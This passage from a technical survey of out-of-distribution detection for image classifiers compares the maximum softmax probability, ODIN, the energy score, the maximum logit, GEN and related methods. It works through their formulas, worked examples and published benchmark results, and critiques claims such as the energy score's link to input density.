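Generalized ODIN is not a post-hoc score, because the classifier must be trained with the new last layer. Most of its improvement comes from that layer. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on resized Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 75.1% for the MSP to 91.8% with the new layer, and to 95.9% with the perturbation added.

The probabilistic explanation is less well supported than these results. Training does not force g(x) to estimate how familiar an input is. When Hsu and colleagues used g(x) as the score in that CIFAR-100 test, without the perturbation, its AUROC was about chance (47% to 51%) for all three versions of the layer. Stronger regularization raised the AUROC to 75% to 78%.

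### New classes or a new appearance

Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets from OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artifacts make detection trivial. These artifacts can't explain the 2017 headline result, which used cropped images. But a crop may show only a patch of an object or scene, and Liang and colleagues found that the cropped sets were statistically further from CIFAR-100 than the resized ones. With either kind of image, a detector could succeed by responding to appearance without recognizing that the classes are new.

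Hsu and colleagues separated the two possibilities with DomainNet, an image collection with 345 classes, each shown in several styles. They trained on photographs of 173 classes and used photographs of the other classes, or drawings, as unfamiliar data. Contrary to the usual convention, they counted drawings of known classes as unfamiliar, so a high AUROC in those rows is not necessarily desirable. They tuned both forms of ODIN on familiar data only.

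| Images counted as unfamiliar | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Quick doodles of known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Quick doodles of new classes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 97.4% |

Both methods rank inputs worse than the plain MSP when only the classes are new. They improve on it when the style changes, and on the doodles the improvement is slightly larger for known classes than for new ones.

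### Later replications

Hsu and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of 15 detectors by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, in which ODIN outperformed several popular alternatives under a less biased test procedure. The results of Zhang and colleagues are more mixed. They tuned on unfamiliar images whose classes did not appear in the test and averaged AUROCs over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. Their comparison also includes TempScale, the MSP with a temperature fitted for calibration.

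| Training data | Group | MSP | TempScale | ODIN | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 88.1% | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 91.0% | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.3% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | near | 76.0% | 77.1% | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | far | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 85.5% |

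ODIN scores below the MSP in every near-OOD group, including one for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and beats it in three of the four far-OOD groups. Generalized ODIN does very well on far-OOD data for the small CIFAR images, but on full ImageNet it barely beats the MSP on far-OOD data and scores five points below it on near-OOD data. TempScale beats the MSP in all eight groups, by at most 2.3 points. A modest temperature is therefore a safer change than the full ODIN procedure when unfamiliar inputs may resemble the training classes. Zhang and colleagues did not report separate results for the large temperature and the perturbation, so it is unclear which causes ODIN's losses.

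## The energy score and its claim to measure input density

ODIN still passes every image through softmax, which discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a post-hoc score that keeps this level:

S(x) = log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax formula, so the score takes one forward pass and needs no tuning. Liu and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that the score follows the probability density of the inputs, so it is high where training data are common and low where they are rare. A score can detect unfamiliar inputs well without following input density, and the evidence that the energy score detects them is quite different from the evidence that it follows density.

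### Deriving the score

An energy-based model assigns a number, the energy, to each possible outcome, and a lower energy means a more likely outcome. The Gibbs distribution, which comes from physics, turns energies into probabilities. For the label y of an input x, it gives

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / [exp(−E(x, 1)/T) + … + exp(−E(x, K)/T)]

Setting E(x, y) = −z_y turns this into softmax with temperature T, so the logits of any classifier can serve as negative energies. The Helmholtz free energy then combines the energies of all the labels into one number:

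E(x) = −T · log[exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

Familiar inputs should have a low free energy, so the detector reverses the sign. At T = 1, this gives S(x).

The link to density takes one more step, which Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) write out in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They apply the Gibbs distribution to pairs of an input and a label, instead of to labels alone. At T = 1,

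p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

where Z adds up the exponentials over all labels and all possible inputs. Summing over the labels and taking the logarithm gives

log p(x) = S(x) − log Z

Z is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for every input. If the model is right, ranking inputs by S(x) is therefore the same as ranking them by density.

### What changes for the three example inputs

| Input | Top logit | Energy score | MSP |
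|---|---|---|---|
| A, the clear dog | 10 | 10.018 | 0.982 |
| B, the bicycle | 5 | 5.018 | 0.982 |
| C, the dog or cat | 9 | 9.693 | 0.500 |

The energy score fixes both of the MSP's ranking errors. A no longer ties with B, and C now ranks above B, so the AUROC rises from 25% to 100%. This improvement depends on the bicycle having lower logits. If its logits were (15, 11, 7), the MSP would still be 0.982, but the energy score would be 15.018 and the bicycle would rank as the most familiar input. The energy score also places the ambiguous C close to A, so it is less useful than the MSP for catching probable misclassifications.

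The two scores are related by a simple identity:

log MSP = top logit − energy score

For A, the log of the MSP is 10 − 10.018 = −0.018, and exp(−0.018) = 0.982. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes useful information. They give the example of a CIFAR-10 image with an MSP of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, and an SVHN house number with an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. The energy gap is much wider, but the MSP already ranks this pair correctly, so the wider gap doesn't improve the AUROC.

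Temperature affects the energy score differently than it affects ODIN. Liu and colleagues found that raising T from 1 to 1,000 made detection worse, and recommend T = 1. A likely reason is that for large T, −E(x) is approximately the mean logit plus the constant T · log K, so the top logit counts no more than any other. The mean logits of A, B and C are 6, 1 and 6.33, so the ambiguous animal would rank above the clear dog. As T approaches zero, the score instead approaches the maximum logit.

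### The CIFAR experiments of 2020

Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six unfamiliar datasets. Two of these, Places365 and Textures, were not in the ODIN tests. Places365 is another collection of scenes, and Textures contains close-ups of patterned surfaces.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
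| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2% | 27.6% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |

The paper emphasizes the 18-point fall in average FPR95, but average AUROC rose by only one point. On Textures and SVHN, the energy score has a better FPR95 than the MSP but a worse AUROC, so it must accept more unfamiliar images than the MSP at some other thresholds.

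With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, and the AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. The energy score was slightly better than ODIN on both training sets. On CIFAR-100, however, it was much worse than the Mahalanobis score, which had an FPR95 of 54.0%. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages.

These results made a case for replacing the MSP on inputs that look very different from CIFAR photographs, but none of the six datasets consists of closely related new classes. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) later compared the two scores on ImageNet. The energy score had an average AUROC of 89.9% on three far-OOD datasets, against 85.3% for the MSP. On NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, the MSP was slightly ahead, at 80.0% to 79.7%.

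Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network to separate the energies of familiar images from those of a large set of outlier images. This lowered the average FPR95 to 3.3%, but the method was no longer post-hoc because it required further training.

### Does training lower the energy of familiar inputs?

The argument for the density claim starts from the usual training loss, cross-entropy. For an input whose correct label is y, the loss is

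−log p_y = S(x) − z_y

Each training step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. Liu and colleagues reason that the correct logit dominates S(x), so training raises the energy score of familiar inputs overall. (In their terms, it lowers the energy.)

This is plausible for inputs that the network already classifies correctly. If a small gradient step could move the logits of one input freely, S(x) would change in proportion to

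p_y − (p_1² + … + p_K²)

This quantity is never negative when the correct label has the highest probability. For A it is about 0.018, so the step barely raises the energy score once the network is confident. For an input with a probability of 0.1 on the correct label and 0.9 on a wrong one, it is 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72. The step would then lower the energy score of a familiar input.

A density model must also give low density to inputs outside the training distribution. Cross-entropy compares labels for the same training image but doesn't compare training images with other images. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) had already used the log-sum-exp formula to define a density, and gives the gradient for fitting that density. One part of the gradient lowers the energy of training images. The other part, which ordinary classifier training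 lacks, raises the energy of images drawn from the model.

### The shift that the loss ignores

A more basic objection follows from the way softmax cancels constants. Take any function c(x) of the input and add its value to all the logits:

z_i′ = z_i + c(x)

Adding the same function c(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities, predicted labels and training loss unchanged, but it changes the energy score from S(x) to S(x) + c(x). Choosing c(x) = −S(x) would give every input an energy score of zero and an AUROC of 50%. Choosing c(x) = −2S(x) would reverse the ranking and turn an AUROC of 92% into 8%. The training loss alone therefore can't determine the energy score.

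Grathwohl and colleagues call this the "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" and use it by training the network to model density as well as labels. Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to an ordinary classifier, trained only to predict labels, so that freedom remains. Their claim that energy scores are "provably aligned" with input density is therefore too strong. Burapacheep and Li (also a co-author of the energy paper) say that many scores for classifiers cannot be rigorously interpreted as log-likelihoods.

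The objection does not show that the energy of real networks is arbitrary, because a network computes all its logits from the same activations through one last layer and so can't add just any function to them. In the ideal arrangement that Pearce and colleagues describe, each input's logits sum to zero, so no common shift is possible and the energy score equals minus the average log-probability across classes. The softmax output would then fully determine the energy score, but this would not make the energy a density, and the score would still weight the probabilities differently from the MSP.

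*TriScore* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which some classes have systematically larger logits for reasons unrelated to the input. It estimates each class's average logit on familiar data and subtracts it before computing the energy score. This corrects a fixed offset for each class but can't correct a shift that varies between inputs.

### What would make the density reading hold

One solution is to train the log-sum-exp to estimate input density. Grathwohl and colleagues did this in their Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) by combining cross-entropy with the density gradient. JEM's log-sum-exp estimates log p(x), up to a constant, to the extent that this difficult training succeeds. The table compares this score with others for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The energy result comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from Grathwohl and colleagues. Glow is a generative model that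 estimates density directly, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

| Score | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log density, Glow | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| Log density, JEM | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| MSP, JEM | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| MSP, ordinary classifier | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Energy score, ordinary classifier | 91% | 87% | 78% |

JEM's log density uses the same formula as the energy score, and there is more reason to think it measures density, but it is the worse detector on all three datasets. Glow assigns almost every house number a higher density than typical CIFAR-10 images. The energy score's success at detection is therefore poor evidence that it measures the density of images, and measuring density might not even be desirable. Grathwohl and colleagues note that an isolated point can have high density while the region around it has so little probability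 that samples almost never land there. They found that JEM detected unfamiliar images much better with a score based on how steeply the log density changes around the input.

Burapacheep and Li instead restrict the form of the features. They train the network so that the activations h(x) have length 1, and they assume that the activations of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere. For a class with mean direction μ_i, the density is proportional to exp(μ_i · h/τ), where τ controls the spread and is the same for every class. If all classes are equally common, it follows that

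τ · log[exp(μ_1 · h/τ) + … + exp(μ_K · h/τ)] = τ · log p(h) + constant

The left side is an energy score at temperature τ, and ranking by it is the same as ranking by the density of the activations, though not of the images. This holds only if the assumed distribution is right. We can't confirm this from good classification, because an extra factor g(h) shared by every class density would cancel out of the class probabilities, just as c(x) does.

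### Feature changes that leave the energy unchanged

Even a well-behaved energy score depends on the activations only through the logits. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, examine what this leaves out. Suppose an unfamiliar input has the activations of a familiar one plus a change δ. If Wδ = 0, the logits are identical, and so is every score computed from them:

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

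The changes δ with this property form the null space of W. A layer with more features than classes always has one. The Wide ResNet in *FEVER-OOD* has 128 features, so if W has full rank, the null space has 118 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 28 for CIFAR-100 (the paper prints 18). Outside the null space, W stretches some directions much less than others. The least-stretched direction corresponds to the smallest singular value of W, and a large change in the activations along it may barely alter the logits.

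Isaac-Medina and colleagues add a layer that reduces the number of features, and they penalize a small least singular value during training. They tested this on detectors that already train with artificial outliers. For one detector, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the average FPR95 fell from 40.0% to 35.9% and the AUROC rose from 91.6% to 93.1%. The paper reports the fall in FPR95 as 10.13%, which is a relative decrease.

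The proof that these directions exist is sound, but the experiments don't show how often unfamiliar inputs fall along them. On CIFAR-10, shrinking the features from 128 to 96 lowered one detector's FPR95 from 33.3% to 29.9%. Shrinking them to 10, which should remove the null space completely, raised the FPR95 to 37.2%, although the AUROC improved slightly. The extra layer also changes what the network learns, and each setting had only one random seed.

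*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) recovers some of the neglected information without retraining. It splits the activations into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a residual at right angles to it. For each class, it computes the average direction of the residual in training images. A new input's residual score is the cosine of the angle between its residual and the average direction for its predicted class. CORE puts this score and the energy score on a common scale and adds them. The table gives each network's average AUROC over eight unfamiliar datasets.

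| Network and training data | Energy | Residual alone | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

The average gain over energy alone is 4.3 points. On ImageNet, about 13 training images per class are enough to compute the residual directions.

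The residual can affect every logit except the predicted class's, so the paper is only partly right to describe it as the part that the classifier discards. ViT-B, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its last layer may have no null space. Swin-B, another transformer, has 1,024 features, which leaves a null space of only 24 dimensions if W has full rank. Yet these two networks show the largest gains. Much of the useful information probably reaches their logits and is lost only when the energy formula reduces them to one number.

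CORE does not outperform energy alone on every near-OOD test. With ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, CORE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for energy alone. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute this to very similar classes having similar residuals. With Swin-B, however, CORE improved near-OOD detection on NINCO from 84.4% to 90.9%.

### A model in which the ranking reverses

The energy score assumes that larger logits mean stronger evidence that an input is familiar. This assumption fails for models that predict how long cancer patients will survive or remain free of recurrence. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the score on such models in *CURE-OOD*, using CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Each model was trained on scans made with one range of scanner settings, such as 2 mm slices, and the unfamiliar scans had a different setting, such as 2.5 mm slices.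 Most benchmarks would count these scans as familiar because the change is a covariate shift, but it matters here because the models generally predicted survival less accurately on them.

The 16 models covered every combination of four outcomes and four scanner settings. The energy score's AUROC was below 50% for 15 of them, and its average for each outcome was between 41% and 45%. Each test used 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar scans, so each AUROC has a standard error of about four percentage points. Results of 47% or 48% could be chance, but the lowest, at 36%, are clear reversals.

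Zhao and colleagues explain that survival logits describe risk over time. Training makes them strongly negative for typical patients, most of whom have no event in the early intervals. On unfamiliar scans, the logits are closer to zero, which raises the energy score instead of lowering it.

The model's formula makes the reversal easier to understand. The outcome "no event in any interval" has a logit of exactly zero, and for any outcome the log-probability equals its logit minus the energy score. The energy score is therefore

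S(x) = −log P(no event)

The energy score ranks patients by their predicted risk, and the detector treats the patients at highest risk as the most familiar. Leaving the zero logit out of the sum would produce the same ranking.

Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative, HazardDev, which adds up how far a patient's predicted risk in each interval exceeds the training average. It treats high predicted risk as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, and its average AUROCs for the four outcomes range from 56.0% to 58.7%. Reversing the sign of the energy score would give 54.7% to 58.7%, so most of HazardDev's advantage over energy comes from reversing the direction. Neither sign is safe in general, because a different scanner change could lower the predicted risk instead.

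## The maximum logit and what softmax normalization removes

The simplest score that keeps the overall level of the logits is the largest logit itself:

S(x) = max(z_1, …, z_K)

The clear dog (A) scores 10, the bicycle (B) 5 and the ambiguous animal (C) 9. The energy score gives the same order and the same AUROC of 100%, and it has the same weakness if the bicycle's logits happen to be high.

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed the maximum logit as a baseline for classifiers with hundreds of classes, and they added larger tests in the 2022 version. They did not claim that the formula was mathematically new. Their point was that small datasets hide a weakness of the MSP.

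### Similar classes share the probability

The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are fairly distinct, but ImageNet has many classes that look alike. Suppose a 1,000-class network is given an image of a husky, and ten similar dog breeds each get a logit of 10 while the other 990 classes get 0. Softmax splits nearly all the probability among the ten breeds, so the MSP is only 0.10. An unfamiliar object with one logit of 6 and 999 logits of 0 has an MSP of 0.29, so the MSP ranks it as more familiar than the husky. The maximum logit is 10 for the husky and 6 for the object, so it ranks the husky as more familiar.

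Hendrycks and colleagues tried a second remedy, KL matching, which uses only softmax probabilities. For each predicted class, it averages the softmax outputs of familiar validation images to get a typical pattern, then measures how far a new input's probabilities are from the closest pattern. An image of a husky can therefore still look typical when its probability is spread over ten breeds. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-50 networks.

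| Training data | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Maximum logit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| ImageNet | LSUN (scenes) | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Computer-generated blobs | 80% | 79% | 99% |
| Places365 | Textures | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Places365 | Places69 (new kinds of scene) | 61% | 64% | 65% |
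| Places365 | Computer-generated blobs | 72% | 98% | 93% |

With two kinds of random noise included, the maximum logit averages 87.2% on ImageNet and KL matching averages 88.7%. The paper reports an average of 85.2% for the MSP, but the rows in its table average 83.8%. On Places365, the maximum logit and KL matching both average 85.8%, ten points above the MSP. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit gains only 0.14 points. This fits the explanation about similar classes, and the KL matching results show that a score can handle such classes without using the raw logits.

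In the 2022 tests, Hendrycks and colleagues used networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, the full version of which has about 22,000 classes. For unfamiliar images, they collected Species, a dataset of over 700,000 photographs of organisms outside those classes. The maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 54.6% to 63.2% for a convolutional network, and by about eight points for two other designs. With the convolutional network, the MSP reached only 40.1% on amphibians, so it usually gave new amphibians higher confidence than familiar images. The maximum logit raised this to 48.3%, still no better than chance. The paper states that the maximum logit outperformed the MSP on every test set, but on mammals it was slightly worse for two of the three networks.

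### Several labels at once, and street scenes

A multi-label classifier can label one picture as both "dog" and "chair". It passes each logit through a separate sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to get the probability that the label applies, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Applying softmax to these logits instead would force the probabilities to add up to 1, and a picture that clearly shows two known objects would get an MSP of about 0.5.

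For a classifier trained with a sigmoid loss, softmax also removes the difference between a label that is present and one that is absent. The logits (6, 2, −2) and (−2, −6, −10) have the same gaps, so they have the same MSP of 0.982, but the sigmoid gives the top label a probability of 99.8% in the first case and 12% in the second. Adding a constant to every logit changes the sigmoid loss, so training determines the overall level of the logits, unlike in an ordinary softmax classifier.

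Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks for two multi-label photo collections on 20 new classes, including dolphins, sunflowers and croissants. Replacing the MSP with the maximum logit raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 90.9% on PASCAL VOC and from 70.7% to 90.3% on MS-COCO. These gains count against softmax but not against all probabilities, because the sigmoid always increases with its logit and the largest sigmoid probability would therefore rank images exactly as the maximum logit does.

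In the third test, the network classified every pixel of a street scene, and the detector had to find the pixels belonging to unfamiliar objects. StreetHazards places 250 kinds of object in simulated streets, and BDD-Anomaly uses real street images with motorcycles, trains and bicycles held out of training. The AUROC rose from 87.7% to 89.3% on StreetHazards and from 87.7% to 92.6% on BDD-Anomaly.

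StreetHazards has only 12 training classes, so a large number of classes can't explain the gain there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the borders between objects matter. Where a road meets a pavement, the two classes may have equally high logits, as in input C. The MSP then falls to about 0.5, but the maximum logit can stay high across the border.

False alarms remain a problem for any threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues count unfamiliar pixels as positives, so their FPR95 is a false-alarm rate, which fell from 24.5% to 14.0% on BDD-Anomaly. But unfamiliar objects fill only 0.83% of an image on average, so at 14.0% the detector would reject about 18 familiar pixels for each unfamiliar pixel it caught.

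### How far the maximum logit can differ from the energy score

The sum inside the energy score is at least exp(max z), because it contains that term, and at most K · exp(max z), because no term is larger. Taking logarithms gives

maximum logit ≤ energy score ≤ maximum logit + log K

The two scores therefore differ by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The exact difference is −log MSP, which is near zero when one class dominates and reaches log K when all the logits are equal.

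Suppose one input has a top logit of 10 and an MSP of 0.98, and another has a top logit of 9 and an MSP of 0.20. Their energy scores are 10.02 and 10.61, so the energy score ranks the second input higher even though its top logit is lower. In general, if the first input's top logit is higher by g, the energy score reverses the order when the first MSP is more than exp(g) times the second. This cannot happen if g is more than log K, where K is the number of classes.

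The energy score thus gives a bonus to inputs with many plausible classes. This helps a detector accept a husky that resembles ten breeds, but it also makes the detector more likely to accept an unfamiliar object that vaguely resembles hundreds of classes. *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Xiang, 2023) reports average AUROCs on ImageNet of 86.6% for the maximum logit and 87.1% for the energy score. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) reports a larger difference in the opposite direction for ResNet-50-D, a refined version of ResNet-50, with 75.5% for the maximum logit and 71.3% for the energy score.

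### What the size of a logit records

Apart from its offset, a logit is the product of the weight length ‖w_i‖, the activation length ‖h(x)‖ and cos θ_i, as in the analysis by Pearce and colleagues. The weight lengths become nearly equal during training, so Zhang and Xiang treat them as constant and test the largest cosine over the classes and the activation length as separate scores. The table shows average AUROCs over six unfamiliar datasets for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with three losses. Focal loss gives more weight to training images that the network classifies poorly, and center loss pulls the activations of each class together.

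| Training loss | MSP | Largest cosine | Activation length | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.2% | 81.8% | 56.9% | 81.0% |
| Cross-entropy with center loss | 74.9% | 79.0% | 64.9% | 79.0% |
| Focal loss | 82.1% | 81.5% | 43.9% | 80.2% |

In Zhang and Xiang's results with cross-entropy, the largest cosine beats the MSP by 5.6 points and the maximum logit by 0.8, even though it doesn't depend on activation length. This suggests that the MSP and the maximum logit don't differ mainly because softmax largely normalizes length away, which is Zhang and Xiang's explanation. Softmax also doesn't remove length, since shorter activations act like a higher temperature. Neither the cosine nor the maximum logit divides by a sum over competing classes, as the MSP does.

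With focal loss, activation length alone does worse than chance, so the unfamiliar images tend to have longer activations than the familiar ones. In this case, the MSP beats the maximum logit by almost two points. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also reports that unfamiliar inputs can have long activations, which raise their scores.

Zhang and Xiang propose a weighted sum of cosine and length, with the weight tuned on random noise. For the cross-entropy network this gives 82.3%, barely more than the cosine alone. Changing the training has a much larger effect. When they trained with a last layer that uses only the angle, length alone reached 76.4%, and 89.9% with center loss added. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) likewise report that normalizing activation lengths during training frees the lengths from constraints that the usual loss imposes, which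 preserves information useful for detection.

### Missing features and new features

Activation length can still carry some information about familiarity. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han compared scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the scores sensitive to activation length did best overall. On six unfamiliar datasets, the average AUROC was 93.4% for the MSP, 94.4% for the maximum logit and 94.5% for the energy score.

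One explanation is Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, which says that scores fall when known features are missing, not when new ones appear. Zhang and Xiang's measurements are consistent with it. Throughout training on CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images produced shorter activation vectors on average than familiar test images. For the one class they examined in detail, familiar images produced larger activations in the channels that the last layer weighted more heavily.

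Wang, Vaze and Han compared the largest activation at four depths of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. For the six held-out classes, the activations were similar to those for the familiar classes in the early layers and differed only later. For SVHN house numbers, they differed clearly in the early layers and became more similar towards the end. A network can therefore respond differently to an unfamiliar image in its early layers and lose much of that difference before it computes the logits. These observations fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because none of these experiments tested how adding or removing a feature changes the score.

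If the hypothesis is right, logit scores should fail in at least three situations. They should miss an unfamiliar object made up of known features, as when a network labels handwritten digits as ankle boots. This could also explain the near-chance results on amphibians, since a new frog shares most of its visible features with known frogs. Logit scores should also miss an unknown machine pictured beside a dog, because the dog's features are still present. Finally, they should wrongly flag a known object if its usual features are hidden or altered.

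Wang, Vaze and Han's results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet show the last of these failures. They compared altered images of known classes with images of new classes and counted both as unfamiliar.

| Images counted as unfamiliar | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, digitally corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| Known classes in drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 80.5% | 86.7% |
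| New classes, easier set (ImageNet-SSB) | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| New classes, harder set (ImageNet-SSB) | 75.0% | 75.1% |

The maximum logit raised the average from 75.5% to 77.9% across all tests of altered appearance, but only from 80.68% to 80.74% across all tests of new classes, which also included birds. Nearly all of its advantage here comes from rejecting known classes whose appearance has changed, which is a disadvantage for a classifier that should still recognize a drawing of a dog.

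### Strong detection from softmax probabilities alone

The GEN score of Liu, Lochman and Zach uses nothing but the softmax output. It is a generalized entropy with its sign reversed, computed over the M largest probabilities:

S(x) = −[p_1^γ (1 − p_1)^γ + … + p_M^γ (1 − p_M)^γ]

Each term is zero when its probability is 0 or 1, so the score is highest when one class has all the probability. With the recommended γ = 0.1, a probability of 0.000001 still contributes about 0.25, and one of 0.001 contributes about 0.50. The score can therefore distinguish an input whose remaining classes are nearly impossible from one whose remaining classes are just unlikely. For 1,000 classes, Liu, Lochman and Zach use M = 100, because random variation among the smallest probabilities would otherwise dominate the sum.

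The husky from the earlier example scores −34.1 and the unfamiliar object −48.8, so GEN ranks them correctly although the MSP does not. The husky's ten plausible breeds lower its score much less than the long tail of small probabilities lowers the object's. Dog A and bicycle B still receive the same score.

The table gives average AUROCs for six networks trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images come from Textures and three collections with new classes, including one collection chosen to fool classifiers.

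| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 82.8% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Average | 81.6% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 85.7% |

GEN performs best on five of the six networks. On three of those five, even the MSP beats both logit scores, the maximum logit and the energy score. On the sixth network, ViT, both logit scores are slightly ahead of GEN and far ahead of the MSP.

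Liu, Lochman and Zach tried different values of γ and M on the same out-of-distribution datasets used in these results, which probably inflates GEN's results. On two scene datasets they had held out, GEN still did best among the post-hoc scores, but by only about one point. Ordinary entropy, which has neither parameter, averages 83.1% over the six networks, more than either logit score.

### When the common shift helps

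Replacing the MSP with the maximum logit changes two things at once, which a simple split makes visible:

maximum logit = mean logit + (maximum logit − mean logit)

The maximum logit is the mean logit plus the lead over the mean, which is 6 + 4 for A, 1 + 4 for B, and 6.33 + 2.67 for C. Softmax discards the mean logit, which is the common shift, but preserves the lead. The lead alone ranks the husky above the unfamiliar object, at 9.9 to 6.0. Only pairs like A and B, which have the same lead, need the common shift to distinguish them.

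The best available evidence on real networks comes from ODIN. At its usual temperature of 1,000, ODIN ranks inputs almost entirely by this lead, apart from the effect of its perturbation. In the GEN comparison, ODIN's average AUROC was within one point of the maximum logit's on all six networks. On ViT, the averages were 94.57% for ODIN and 94.56% for the maximum logit. The GEN paper took the ODIN results from earlier work and doesn't give the temperature. If it was 1,000, the common shift added almost nothing, and the maximum logit's large advantage over the MSP on ViT comes from how it weights the gaps between logits.

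Discarding the shift loses useful information when the overall level of the logits has a definite meaning, as in multi-label classifiers, where it separates "one of these is present" from "none of these is present". In a softmax classifier, the training loss does not constrain the level, and whether it tracks how familiar an input is has to be checked for each network. Activation length, which affects both the level and the gaps between logits, needs the same check.

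Wang, Vaze and Han also tested Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. On the six unfamiliar datasets, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC fell to 87.8% for the MSP, 86.6% for the maximum logit and 83.5% for the energy score, reversing their order. In tests with held-out classes, however, the maximum logit still beat the MSP, 90.7% to 89.1%. Even with a single training method, the better score depends on which unfamiliar inputs the detector will face.

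## Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations: ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE

The maximum logit and the energy score use the network's logits unchanged. Four methods published between 2021 and 2023 edit the penultimate activations h(x), or the weights that multiply them, and then compute an ordinary score, usually the energy, from the new logits. In the first ImageNet tests, the energy score alone accepted 58% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, while the edited versions accepted between 22% and 35%.

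ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations, but this example uses only five, h(x) = (6, 3, 2, 1, 0), to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. None is negative because the penultimate layer of networks like this ends in a ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

### ReAct: capping the largest activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, proposed limiting every activation to a cap c:

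h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

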